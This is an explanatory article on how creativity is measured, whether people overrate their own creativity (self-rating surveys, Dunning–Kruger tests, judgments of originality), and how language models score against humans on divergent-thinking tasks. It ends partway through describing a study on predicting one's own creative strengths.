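# How people judge their own creativity, and what comparisons with machines show

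## What creativity tests and self-ratings measure

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and worthwhile. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly by scoring people's answers to short tasks or asking people to rate themselves. The ratings tend to show the better-than-average effect, in which most people rate themselves above the average person. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) note in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* that creativity is often seen as uniquely human. That view has looked less secure since researchers began giving the same tasks to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether people overrate their creativity and whether machines now match it are partly questions about measurement, because the tests and ratings each capture only part of what creativity means.

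### What counts as creative

People call persons, processes and products creative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out, and most definitions start from the product. Under what psychologists call the standard definition, a product is creative if it is new and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or suited to the task. A meaningless string of letters can be new but worthless, so novelty alone is not enough. The idea only has to be new to the person who has it. A student who comes up with a theory of free will without knowing that philosophers have defended it for millennia has still had a creative idea. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls such ideas psychologically creative, and calls an idea historically creative if nobody had it before.

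The value condition has more critics. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate new torture device that is no good even for torture, because it kills its victims before they suffer much. It doesn't benefit its inventor either, but Hills and Bird think it may well be creative. Most psychologists still treat value as a requirement for creativity.

A bigger problem is turning the definition of creativity into a score. Unlike a sum, a request for creative ideas has endlessly many possible answers and no clear, objective standard for judging them, as Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) observe in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*. Even if judges can score originality and usefulness, someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and Kim and Runco (2026) show in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the obvious methods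 go wrong. Adding the scores gives an airplane made of cinder blocks a high mark, because its originality makes up for its uselessness. Multiplying them correctly gives the airplane zero, but it also gives 0.25 to an idea that scores 0.5 on both counts, which makes a middling idea look poor. Kim and Runco propose taking the square root of the product, which brings the middling idea back to 0.5, and adjusting the weights where one quality matters more.

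Their formula can also include other ingredients. If intention is one of them and a machine has none, every purely machine-made work scores zero, however good it is. No experiment could change that score, because it follows from the definition. Studies that compare people with machines mostly avoid this problem by judging only the product, which counts as creative if people would call it creative coming from a human.

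Psychologists also distinguish everyday creative ability, often called "little-c", from eminent achievement, or "Big-C". People use the first to improvise a dinner or think of a good birthday present. The second wins the Nobel Prizes, Oscars and Pulitzers that Noba, an online psychology textbook, mentions as rewards for the best ideas. Eminent achievement takes more than having ideas, and Haase and colleagues add refinement, testing and evaluation, and then recognition by other people. A test that lasts a few minutes can give some indication of everyday ability, but it can't measure these later stages.

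### Unusual uses for a brick

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas from one starting point. Convergent thinking, by contrast, means using all the available information to reach a single answer. The Alternate Uses Task (AUT), one of the most widely used tests of divergent thinking, gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object.

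Suppose someone asked to list uses for a brick writes a garden step, a barbecue, a paperweight, a bookstand, and a doorstop to keep a door from slamming in a strong wind. Researchers usually give a list like this up to four scores.

Fluency is the number of distinct ideas, here five. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into. A coder who files the step and the barbecue under building, the paperweight and the doorstop under weights, and the bookstand under supports would count three, though another coder might count four. To limit such disagreement, *The Relation between Resting State Connectivity and Creativity in Adolescents* used a trained rater, who sorted brick answers into 35 categories fixed beforehand, among them building, load and toy. Elaboration is the amount of detail. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving*,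 a study of Parkinson's patients, gave no points when the answer was just "doorstop" and two points when it was a doorstop for a slamming door in a strong wind.

One way to measure originality, meaning how rare or unexpected ideas are, is to count how many participants gave each answer. In *The rhythmic mind*, a study of music and creative confidence, an answer earned two points if fewer than 2% of participants gave it, one point if 2–5% did, and nothing if it was more common. In *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity*, the two-point cutoff was 1%, so an answer that 1.5% of people gave would be worth two points in the first study and one in the second. Scores also depend on the size of the group. With 40 participants, an answer that only one person gave has a frequency of 2.5%, so no answer can earn two points under the 2% rule. If researchers add up the points over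 all answers, people who give more answers also tend to score higher.

The other way is to ask judges. Unlike a frequency count, they can tell an odd but clever use from one that is only odd, though their judgments need checking.

Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of .27 with other creativity-related measures. This was the strongest link of any individual trait in the analysis, but it accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people on those measures. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, call divergent thinking a reliable indicator of real-world achievement, which seems generous. Haase and colleagues call it an indicator of creative potential, which fits the correlation better.

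### What it means for raters to agree

Lebuda and colleagues, for example, used judges to score creativity in the second of their two studies. They asked 317 people to list creative uses for a brick, a car tire and a pen. Six judges independently rated every answer from 0 (not creative at all) to 4 (very creative). Each person's score was the average of their three best answers, so adding weak ideas did not raise or lower it.

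The raters agreed well. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than the quirks of individual judges. It was between 0.80 and 0.83 for the three objects. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, a study of people with symptoms of ADHD and autism, it was 0.69 to 0.78 for two trained coders.

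High agreement shows that the judges share a standard, but not that the standard is good. Six people with similar tastes could all mark down an idea that was ahead of its time. Training makes agreement harder to interpret, because coders who learn the same rules will agree partly for that reason. The Consensual Assessment Technique, an established method, guards against this by using judges who have not conferred or received training from the researchers.

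Agreement between raters doesn't make the test a consistent measure of a person. Lebuda and colleagues also calculated how consistently people performed from one object to the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The figure was 0.53 with two objects and 0.69 with three. Someone who is inventive with a tire may be ordinary with a pen. So when a person's self-estimate and test score disagree, some of the gap may come from the test's inconsistency.

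Human raters are also slow, and software has begun to replace them. Domanti and colleagues report that scores from a system built on language models correlated at 0.81 with those of human raters. Haase and colleagues used this kind of automated scoring, so in some comparisons of people and machines, a machine is also the rater.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Self-ratings can be absolute or relative, and Lebuda and colleagues used both. For the absolute rating, people moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with the statement "I can come up with creative ideas." For the relative rating, the slider ran from everybody else having more creative ideas to the person having more than everybody else. They compared both ratings with people's percentiles, the share of participants who scored below them. Only the relative rating can be checked directly against a ranking, because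 someone who agrees 70 out of 100 with a vague statement is not really predicting that they will land at the 70th percentile.

"Overconfident" is also ambiguous. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher among other people than you do, like a student who guesses she had the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate, even if the belief is unflattering.

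A person can overestimate without overplacing. Say Anna takes a ten-question quiz on a subject she barely knows. She gets 1 question right and believes she got 2. She also believes that other people got 3 on average, when in fact they got 1, just as she did. Moore and Healy measure overplacement by taking the lead a person thinks they have over others and subtracting the lead they really have:

(believed own score − believed score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)

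For Anna that is (2 − 3) − (1 − 1) = −1. She overestimated her score by one question and underplaced herself by one question on the same quiz.

Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, participants got 0.71 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.50. Yet they underestimated their scores relative to other people's by 1.36 questions. Participants were also overprecise throughout, since the score ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time.

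These distinctions are harder to keep in creativity tasks. People can be wrong about their quiz score without comparing themselves to anyone, because a quiz has right answers to count. A list of uses for a brick doesn't, so researchers tend to convert creativity scores into percentiles. People who judge how well they did are then judging how many others they beat, so a good deal of what looks like overestimation is closer to overplacement.

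Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested people across subjects and over time and found mixed evidence that overconfidence is a stable trait. Someone who overrates their driving may therefore still judge their own short stories fairly.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. During training, it guesses each next word in enormous amounts of text, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the guesses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model gives each candidate a probability, the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new word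 included. An early pick can change everything after it, so the same prompt can lead to quite different answers. Answers can vary even when the software always takes the most probable option. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that used this setting and sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 pieces; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the server's workload, which changes how the computer groups its calculations and therefore the tiny rounding errors in them.

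Haase and colleagues gave 14 models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. Each model took the test 100 times with the same prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat the typical human 94 times. Across all the models, single attempts ranged from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th. Naming the test in the prompt raised the average from about the 53rd percentile to the 60th. A study that tests a model once, with one prompt, could therefore report a score far from the model's typical one.

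### The average person and the best

Research in this area compares how creative people think they are, relative to others, with how their scored work ranks. It also compares people with machines on the same task. Both comparisons usually use the average person as the benchmark, which can be misleading.

When most people say they are "above average," they are not necessarily wrong. Most people cannot score above the median, the score of the middle person in the ranking, but Moore and Healy note that most can score above the mean if a few very low scorers drag it down.

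Comparing the average scores of people and machines can mislead because human scores may vary more. On a hypothetical test, people might average 50 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15, while a machine averages 55 with a standard deviation of 5. The machine does better on average, but if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about one human answer in 20 scores above 75, compared with about one machine answer in 30,000. The machine is therefore the better choice for getting a decent idea quickly, but a crowd of people is more likely to produce a brilliant one, for anyone who can sift through many attempts.

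Haase and colleagues found this kind of pattern on the AUT. Each of the 14 models did better than the average human, with mean scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles, but only 3 of 1,061 model answers (0.28%) reached the human top 10%. Domanti and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students and likewise found that the model's scores clustered around the human average. GPT-4o was more original than the less creative students and less original than the more creative ones. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are more useful for illustrating the statistics than for describing current models.

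A single outstanding result from a machine is also weak evidence of what it usually gives an ordinary user. "The best" is a modest standard in these studies. The AUT benchmark that Haase and colleagues used came from 151 people, so its top tenth is about 15 participants who were good at thinking up uses for common objects.

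## Surveys of how creative people say they are

Much of the evidence that people overrate themselves comes from surveys that don't test them. Researchers ask a group of people how they compare with the average person, then check whether the answers could all be true. If 80% of a class say they are funnier than the median student, at least 30% of the class must be wrong, but the answers don't show which students.

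### Four ways of asking

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) gathers research on how people rate themselves against others and sorts it by the type of question asked.

In the direct method, people rate themselves on a single scale whose midpoint represents the average person. Mark Alicke and colleagues used it in 1995 with college students and 40 personality traits, half good (such as "dependable") and half bad (such as "insecure"). Students compared themselves with the average student of the same gender on a seven-point scale from "much less" to "much more". They rated themselves higher than the average student on the good traits and lower on the bad ones.

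In the indirect method, people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, and researchers subtract one rating from the other. Alicke used this method in 1985 with 154 traits, and students again rated themselves more favorably than their average peer.

The most quoted figures come from the forced-choice method, in which people must say whether they are above or below average. In a 1970s survey of about a million students taking the SAT, the US college admission test, 60% thought they were above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94% of faculty called themselves above-average teachers.

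In the percentile method, people estimate what percentage of others they match or beat. In a 1981 study, American and Swedish students compared their driving skill and safety with those of other students at their university. On average, they put themselves well above the 50th percentile.

Zell and colleagues consider the percentile method the least ambiguous, and the Nebraska figure helps to show why. If 94 of 100 teachers deserve a score of 7 out of 10 and the other six deserve a 1, the mean is 6.64, so 94 really are above average. The Nebraska result is therefore mathematically possible, though hard to believe. Percentiles avoid this problem because people's true percentiles average about 50 however lopsided the scores are. If a group's estimates average 65, the group as a whole has overplaced itself. That conclusion holds only if people are comparing themselves with the group that is answering,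 as the student drivers more or less were.

### What an effect of 0.78 means

Zell and colleagues pooled 124 articles containing 291 separate samples and 965,307 people. Five very large studies supplied about 95% of those people, and the other 286 samples averaged 158 people each. The main analysis limited the influence of the very large studies, so the result mostly reflects the smaller ones.

The average effect was 0.78 standard deviations. For a study that used a single scale, the effect is the average self-rating minus the midpoint of the scale, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, an effect of 0.78 means an average self-rating of 4.78. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above the midpoint. An effect of this size is large for psychology, where the usual benchmark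 for a large effect is 0.8 and the typical effect in research on personality and social behavior is about 0.43.

The standard deviation in the formula is the spread of people's answers, not of their real abilities, so 0.78 doesn't measure how much better than average people think they are. If half of a group choose 4 on the seven-point scale and the other half choose 5, the effect is 1.0, even though nobody claims to be more than slightly better than average. A large effect shows that people lean consistently in one direction, but they may lean only slightly.

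The size also depends on the question. Zell and colleagues found the effect with all four methods, but it was smallest with percentiles:

| Method | Samples | Average effect | Effect if publication bias is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 7 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Direct | 120 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | 102 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Percentile | 45 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

(Another 17 samples used more than one method.) The last column addresses possible publication bias. Zell and colleagues included only published articles, so their averages are too high if journals tend to reject studies that find no effect. Several milder corrections left the overall figure between 0.70 and 0.76. The most severe, which assumes that journals strongly favor studies finding the effect, reduced it to 0.50. The percentile studies give the clearest evidence of bias in self-ratings, but their estimate of its size is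 the least certain because this correction reduced it the most.

The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and the harshest correction reduced the figure for abilities to 0.09. In seven samples that rated both easy and hard abilities, people put themselves well above average on the easy ones (1.10) but below average on the hard ones (−0.52). These differences make it hard to predict how people will rate their creativity. "I'm a creative person" sounds like a description of personality, but coming up with ideas is an ability, and people may find it easy or hard depending on what they have in mind.

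Boasting doesn't seem to explain the effect. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought they were above average would bet money on outranking others, and in which paying people for accurate self-assessments did not remove the bias. Students made up a majority of the samples, but everyone else showed almost exactly the same effect. Researchers have found it in truck drivers, prisoners and nationally representative samples of Americans, though its size differs between cultures.

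### What American freshmen say

The best long-running figures on creativity come from a survey of students entering American colleges, run by the Higher Education Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students usually fill it in at registration, at orientation or in the first few weeks of class. They compare themselves with the average person their age on a list of qualities, choosing from "highest 10%", "above average", "average", "below average" and "lowest 10%". This is close to the direct method, with "average" as the midpoint. The institute's tables combine the top two answers.

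In 2013, 54.4% of students put themselves above average or in the top tenth for creativity. Six years later, Stolzenberg, Aragon and colleagues (2020), in *The American Freshman*, reported 53.5%. The tables that the Higher Education Research Institute (2026) published for the 2025 survey give 51.8%. Here are those figures alongside related abilities:

| Year | Students | Creativity | Artistic ability | Writing ability | Academic ability |
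|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 165,743 | 54.4% | 28.6% | 46.8% | 72.1% |
| 2019 | 95,505 | 53.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 68.9% |
| 2025 | 16,431 | 51.8% | 32.3% | 53.4% | 71.2% |

The 2013 and 2019 figures are weighted to represent all first-time, full-time students at four-year colleges in the United States. Fewer colleges took part in 2025, so the institute left that year's data unweighted and warned that they are not nationally representative. Students at public four-year colleges (not counting universities) made up only 14% of the 2025 respondents, compared with about 29% of the students represented by the 2019 figures.

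That change could explain the rise of nearly seven points in writing ability. In 2019 the share of students who rated their writing above average ranged from 41% at public four-year colleges to 57% at private universities, so a different mix of colleges can change the overall figure substantially. The small decline in creativity could have the same cause. Only the 2025 survey came after ChatGPT, but it would be a mistake to attribute the rise or the decline to chatbots.

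Students don't tick "above average" for everything. In 2019, about three quarters did so for their drive to achieve and their understanding of other people, but only 39% did for public speaking and 12% for computer programming. Creativity falls in between at 53.5%, far below the 94% of the Nebraska faculty, and artistic ability is lower, at 31.6%. At least one student in five must therefore have claimed above-average creativity without claiming above-average artistic ability. This suggests that many freshmen don't see creativity as mainly a matter of being good at art.

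### Could most of them be right?

Adding up the answers works as a test only when people compare themselves with one another. The freshmen compared themselves with everyone their age, including people who never went to college, so they may be above average. In 2025, 47% of them reported an average high-school grade of A or A+. Most of the 71% who called themselves academically above average may well have been correct.

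Even a weak link between academic ability and creativity could make most college entrants more creative than average. Suppose that four-year colleges take the academically stronger half of an age group, that academic ability has a correlation of 0.2 with creativity, and that both follow a bell curve. About 56% of entrants would then be more creative than the median person their age. That is slightly more than the 54% who said they were above average in 2013, so on these assumptions the survey is not evidence of overplacement.

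However, the students could also call themselves average. If they used that answer for the middle fifth of their age group, only about 46% of the entrants should have rated themselves higher, and the actual share was 8 points above that. If "average" meant the middle third, about 39% should have done so, and the excess was 15 points. Whether freshmen overrate their creativity, and by how much, therefore depends on what they take "average" to mean, which the survey doesn't define.

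The differences between colleges give some reason to doubt that selection explains much. If selective colleges also admitted more creative students, and those students knew they were creative, creativity ratings should rise with academic ones. In the 2019 figures from Stolzenberg and colleagues, the share of students claiming above-average academic ability rose from 60% at public four-year colleges to 76% at public universities and 83% at private universities. For creativity, the shares were 55%, 52% and 57%. Keene State College in New Hampshire found in 2013 that its students rated themselves 21% lower than their national peers on academic ability but 11% higher on creativity.

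Students' ratings of their own creativity may differ little between colleges because students have very little to judge their creativity by, whereas they can judge their academic standing from grades and admission letters. Another possible explanation is that students compare themselves with their classmates, whatever the question says, which would hide real differences between colleges. This seems less likely, because students don't seem to do it when they rate their academic ability, or at least not enough to hide the differences there.

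Skewed scores are less likely to justify the freshmen's self-ratings than the Nebraska teachers'. Most teachers could be above the mean if a few scored very low, but creative accomplishment probably skews the other way. If nine out of ten students have never sold a painting and the tenth has sold 20, the mean is two paintings and nine of the ten are below it. A student who judged creativity by what people have produced, and took "average" to mean the mean, should usually say "below average". Most students could still be right to say "above average" if they were thinking of a basic knack for ideas that nearly everyone has and a few people lack. In any case, someone who pictures "the average person" is probably picturing a typical one, which is closer to the median.

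Freshmen also don't represent the public well. The national figures leave out two-year colleges and people who never enrolled, and nearly all the respondents are about 18. Zell and colleagues found that the better-than-average effect is smaller in studies of older people, with a predicted size of 0.88 at age 20, 0.66 at 45 and 0.44 at 70. If self-ratings of creativity follow the same pattern, a smaller share of older adults would rate themselves above average. But the studies compared different people rather than following the same people as they aged, so the difference could reflect age, generation or both.

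The hardest problem is that each student decides what "creative" means. Zell and colleagues note that the effect is stronger for vague qualities than for precise ones, presumably because people define vague ones in ways that suit them. One student may be thinking of the stories she writes, another of the excuses he invents, and another of fixing a broken-down car with a belt and some tape. All three could be right that they are better than most people at what they have in mind, but their answers would not rank them on any single ability.

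The gap between creativity and artistic ability in the survey fits this account, because artistic ability is narrower and a student who can't draw usually knows it. A simpler explanation also fits: drawing and painting well are hard, and people tend to rate themselves below average at hard things. Asking about a narrower skill wouldn't settle which explanation is right, since narrow skills are often harder too. To find out whether people are wrong about their creativity, researchers have to give everyone the same task and score the results.

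## Self-estimates checked against scored work

After researchers score everyone on the same creative task, they can compare each person's rank with the rank that person guessed. Kaufman, Evans and Baer noted in *The American Idol Effect* (2010) that psychologists had rarely compared students' ratings of their own creativity with their creative work. Several teams have since made such comparisons, and they disagree about whether people guess too high or too low.

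### Guessing one's rank

Lebuda and colleagues ran two online studies a year apart, with 425 people in late 2021 and 317 in late 2022. About 60% of participants were university students and about two thirds were women. The 2022 study used a brick, a car tire and a pen, while the 2021 study had only two objects and five judges. The researchers registered their plan for 2022 in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

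Participants estimated, before starting and again after finishing, how their ideas would compare with everyone else's. The table gives the average estimates and the correlation between people's estimates and their actual percentiles.

| Study | Estimated rank before | Estimated rank after | Actual average | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45.2 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
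| 2022 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 50.2 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

On average, people placed themselves 4 to 7 points too low. That is small compared with the spread of individual estimates, which typically lay about 19 points from their average, but it is the opposite of the usual better-than-average effect. Modesty could explain it, though people had little reason to be modest in an anonymous online study. The wording of the question probably doesn't explain it, because if participants took "everybody else" to mean the general public, a group with so many students should, if anything, have guessed above 50.

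A likelier reason is that the task is hard. In both studies, people's estimates fell once they had tried it, and Moore and Healy's participants also ranked themselves too low on hard trivia quizzes. People rated themselves more favorably when the question didn't mention others. Before the task, their agreement with "I can come up with creative ideas" averaged 51 out of 100 in 2021 and 54 in 2022. Lebuda and colleagues infer that people can consider their own work creative and still think other people's is more creative.

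Individuals' guesses about their own creativity were poor. Correlations between self-estimates and scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the absolute and relative ratings. If scores and estimates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that in a random pair of participants, the one with the higher self-estimate also has the higher score about 59% of the time. At a correlation of 0.17, the figure is 55%, compared with 50% by chance.

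The correlation is low partly because people's test scores were inconsistent from one object to the next. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the test's consistency (0.53 in 2021 and 0.69 in 2022), raises it from 0.28 to 0.38 for the first study and to 0.34 for the second. So even a much longer test would probably have found only a modest link between self-estimates and scores. Lebuda and colleagues note that people judge their performance in other areas about as badly.

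### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students who did worst on tests of humor, logic and English grammar thought they had done better than average. They argued that the weakest students also lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write bad sentences and not notice that they are bad. The claim that the least able people overrate themselves most is now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. It could plausibly apply to creativity, since a person who can't think of an unusual use for a pen may not recognize one.

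The classic way to test for the effect is to divide people into quarters by their scores and compare each quarter's self-estimates with its actual ranks. Lebuda and colleagues did this, and got the following errors for the estimates people made after the task:

| Scored creativity | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 24 points too high | 25 points too high |
| Second quarter | 1 point too high | 3 points too high |
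| Third quarter | 15 points too low | 15 points too low |
| Highest quarter | 38 points too low | 37 points too low |

The same pattern appeared with every version of the self-rating. The guesses behind these errors hardly differ, so the pattern supports Kruger and Dunning less strongly than it seems to. The 2021 groups, from the least creative quarter to the most creative, put themselves at roughly the 37th, 38th, 46th and 49th percentiles. The lowest quarter overrated themselves but didn't think they were above average. The highest quarter, whose real average was around the 87th percentile, thought they were in the middle.

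Regression to the mean would produce much the same table even if people did not differ in insight, because extreme scores on one measure tend to go with less extreme scores on a loosely related one. Lebuda and colleagues therefore added two newer tests that the psychologists Gignac and Zajenkowski recommended in 2020.

The Glejser test fits a straight line that predicts people's self-estimates from their creativity scores, then measures how far each estimate lies from that line in either direction. If less creative people have less insight, their estimates should be more scattered, so the distances should shrink as creativity rises. All eight correlations between distance and creativity were negative, as the Dunning–Kruger effect predicts, but they were tiny, from −0.05 to −0.13. Four were statistically significant, and only the estimate of rank made after the task gave a significant result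 in both studies. Even there, creativity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in distance.

If insight grows with creativity, the self-estimates of creative people should follow their scores more closely, so the line relating the two should be nearly flat at the low end and steeper at the high end. Quadratic regression can test for this bend. A curve fitted better than a straight line in one of eight cases, when people estimated their rank before the task in the 2021 study. The curve explained about 1% more of the variation, and this improvement disappeared in the 2022 study.

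A small Dunning–Kruger effect could still exist. Lebuda and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. The least creative people did overrate themselves, as the quartile table shows, but the newer tests give little reason to think this was because they understood their own performance less well than creative people did.

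### Students and children who guessed too high

Pesout and Nietfeld (2021), in *How creative am I?*, found instead that 350 college students overrated themselves when they estimated their percentile on each of three tasks, though by less than people usually do in other subjects. One task asked for ways in which things are alike, and another for ways to improve a product. The third, the Remote Associates Test, gives people three words and asks for a fourth that links them, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Lebuda and colleagues add that the students showed the classic quartile pattern, but that the lowest-scoring quarter overrated themselves by less than in Kruger and Dunning's work.

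It isn't clear why these students guessed too high when Lebuda and colleagues' participants guessed too low. The students overrated themselves on the two open-ended tasks as well as on the Remote Associates Test, which has right answers, so the type of task doesn't seem to explain the difference. Gender may partly explain it. Pesout and Nietfeld found that women were less overconfident than men on every task, so samples that are two thirds women, like Lebuda and colleagues', should give lower estimates than evenly divided ones.

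Age may matter too. The psychologists Marek and Kamila Urban compared four age groups in a 2021 study, which Urban (2024), in *Úloha metakognície pri kreatívnom riešení problémov*, a thesis in Slovak on creative problem-solving, describes in detail. The 262 participants thought of uses for a paper clip. Then they imagined 10 of their peers (100 for the older groups) and said how many would have produced more creative solutions. Their answers can be converted into percentiles:

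| Group | People | Average age | Where they placed themselves, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool | 59 | 5.7 | 62nd percentile |
| Fifth grade | 62 | 10.8 | 55th percentile |
| Secondary school | 49 | 17.3 | 39th percentile |
| University | 92 | 22.5 | 42nd percentile |

The university students rated themselves almost exactly as Lebuda and colleagues' participants did after the 2021 task, so being a student doesn't by itself make people overestimate themselves.

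The Urbans also ran a cluster analysis, a method that groups people who resemble one another on several measures. The largest group, 44% of the participants, did well and underrated themselves. Another 27% did badly and greatly overrated themselves, as the Dunning–Kruger effect predicts. The remaining 29% did just as badly but overrated themselves only a little, which doesn't fit well with the idea that poor performers can't see how badly they did. The group that greatly overrated themselves included 44% of the preschoolers and 13% of the university students. It had members of every age, so overrating oneself is not limited to small children.

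Age may not explain all of the difference between the groups. Boys made up 42% of the preschoolers and 60% of the fifth-graders, but only about 20% of the two older groups were male. If men tend to be more overconfident, as Pesout and Nietfeld's results suggest, some of the apparent effect of age is an effect of gender. The scoring also may not match the question. The Urbans counted how many uses people gave and how varied they were, without scoring originality, but the assistants had told the young children that creative ideas are rare and new. A child who gave three very odd uses for a paper clip would get a low score but could fairly call them creative.

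In a separate study, Urban had 50 kindergartners do two creative tasks and pick out their most original idea in each. The 26 children who picked wrong both times overrated their overall performance by 37 to 49 points out of 100, depending on the task and the question, while the ten who picked correctly both times overrated theirs by 5 to 16 points.

### Judging how original an idea is

People can also misjudge single ideas. In *You may be more original than you think*, Sidi, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2020) asked 61 undergraduates to list uses for ten household items, such as a bucket and a shoelace. For each idea, the students guessed what percentage of their peers had come up with the same one. They consistently guessed too high, so they underrated their own originality.

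The researchers ran two further experiments, one to change how original people were and the other to change how original they felt. In the first, they told some of 101 online participants that people usually gave two answers per object, and told the others that people usually gave six. Those told six produced more ideas and more original ones, but did not rate their ideas as any more original. In the second, the researchers gave 96 other people false feedback during practice. Those told that their answers were highly original had no better ideas than those told the opposite. They rated their ideas more favorably, but still underrated them.

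In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, also titled *You May Be More Original Than You Think*, one of the researchers argues that people assume others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Someone who thinks of using a shoelace as a bookmark finds the idea obvious because they just had it, and assumes many other people had it too.

Part of the error may come from the percentage scale. If 5% of people suggested the bookmark, a guess can be too low by at most 5 points but too high by as many as 95. People who are unsure and guess in the lower half of the scale will overestimate how common their ideas are, even if they have no view of their own originality. The size of the error also depends on how the researchers sort the answers. If they count "bookmark" and "marker for a page in a recipe book" as the same idea, both become more common and the participants' guesses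 look more accurate.

People can underrate their own ideas without ranking themselves too low against others. A woman who thinks 30% of people share her ideas, when only 10% do, has underestimated her originality. She could still rank herself first if she thinks everyone else's ideas are even more common.

A later paper, *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* (2023), helps explain which cues people use to judge an idea. Its main measure was the distance in meaning between the words in an idea and the object, which software estimates from large collections of text. Ideas that are more distant in meaning are usually rarer, but not always. A shovel is close in meaning to a bucket, yet only 1% of participants in the earlier work suggested using a bucket as a shovel. In a new experiment with 252 people, distance in meaning predicted how rare an idea was better than it predicted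 how rare people thought it was. People relied more than they should have on the order in which their ideas had come to them. The experiment also replicated the gap between actual and perceived originality, since people who saw unusual examples in the instructions produced more original ideas than those who saw common ones but did not rate their ideas as more original.

### Expecting to run out of good ideas

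People also misjudge how their creativity changes as they work. In eight studies in *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020), people expected their ideas to get worse over a session, but on average their creativity stayed the same or improved. *Keep Brainstorming* (Kellogg Insight, 2021) describes an experiment in which 165 people who had worked for charities spent five minutes thinking of ways to increase donations. When asked beforehand how creative they would be in each minute, they predicted a decline, but the people who later rated the ideas thought that they became more creative. Another 191 participants made the same mistake even though they judged their ideas after finishing the task.

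Lucas and Nordgren think that people confuse creativity with ease. The first ideas come quickly and later ones take effort, so people wrongly conclude that they are running out of good ideas. Five years earlier, in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (2015), they had found that people also consistently underestimated how many ideas they would have if they kept going.

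This seems to contradict Sidi and colleagues, whose participants correctly judged their later ideas to be more original than their earlier ones. The most likely explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Sidi and colleagues asked how many other people had thought of a specific idea, and it's easy to see that using a bucket as a drum is less common than using it as a stool. Lucas and Nordgren asked people how creative they had been during each minute, which prompts them to think about how well the work was going. People may know that their fifth idea is unusual and still feel they were at their best when the ideas came quickly.

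People who wrongly believe that their best ideas come first may do worse work if the belief leads them to stop early. Lucas and Nordgren held a cartoon-caption contest for students and alumni of the Second City comedy school, with a prize of $150 and up to 15 minutes to write. Contestants who held this belief submitted fewer captions, and professional comedians rated fewer of their captions as highly creative. But the contest doesn't prove that the belief caused these results, because the researchers measured it without changing it. Some contestants may have learned from experience that their own best jokes come early.

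Experience with creative work seems to help people judge their own creativity. Among 163 other participants, those who often did creative work expected to be about equally creative throughout the session. This was still too pessimistic, but closer to the truth than the decline the others predicted. Most research on self-estimates relies heavily on students, so it may understate how well people in creative jobs judge themselves. Lebuda and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own samples.

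### Predicting one's strong points

A person who doesn't know how they compare with others might still know what they are good at. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 32 university students the names of ten objects, such as a chopstick, a helmet and a newspaper. The students had 30 seconds to rank the objects by how creative they expected to be with each. They then spent two minutes per object naming aloud as many unusual uses as they could.

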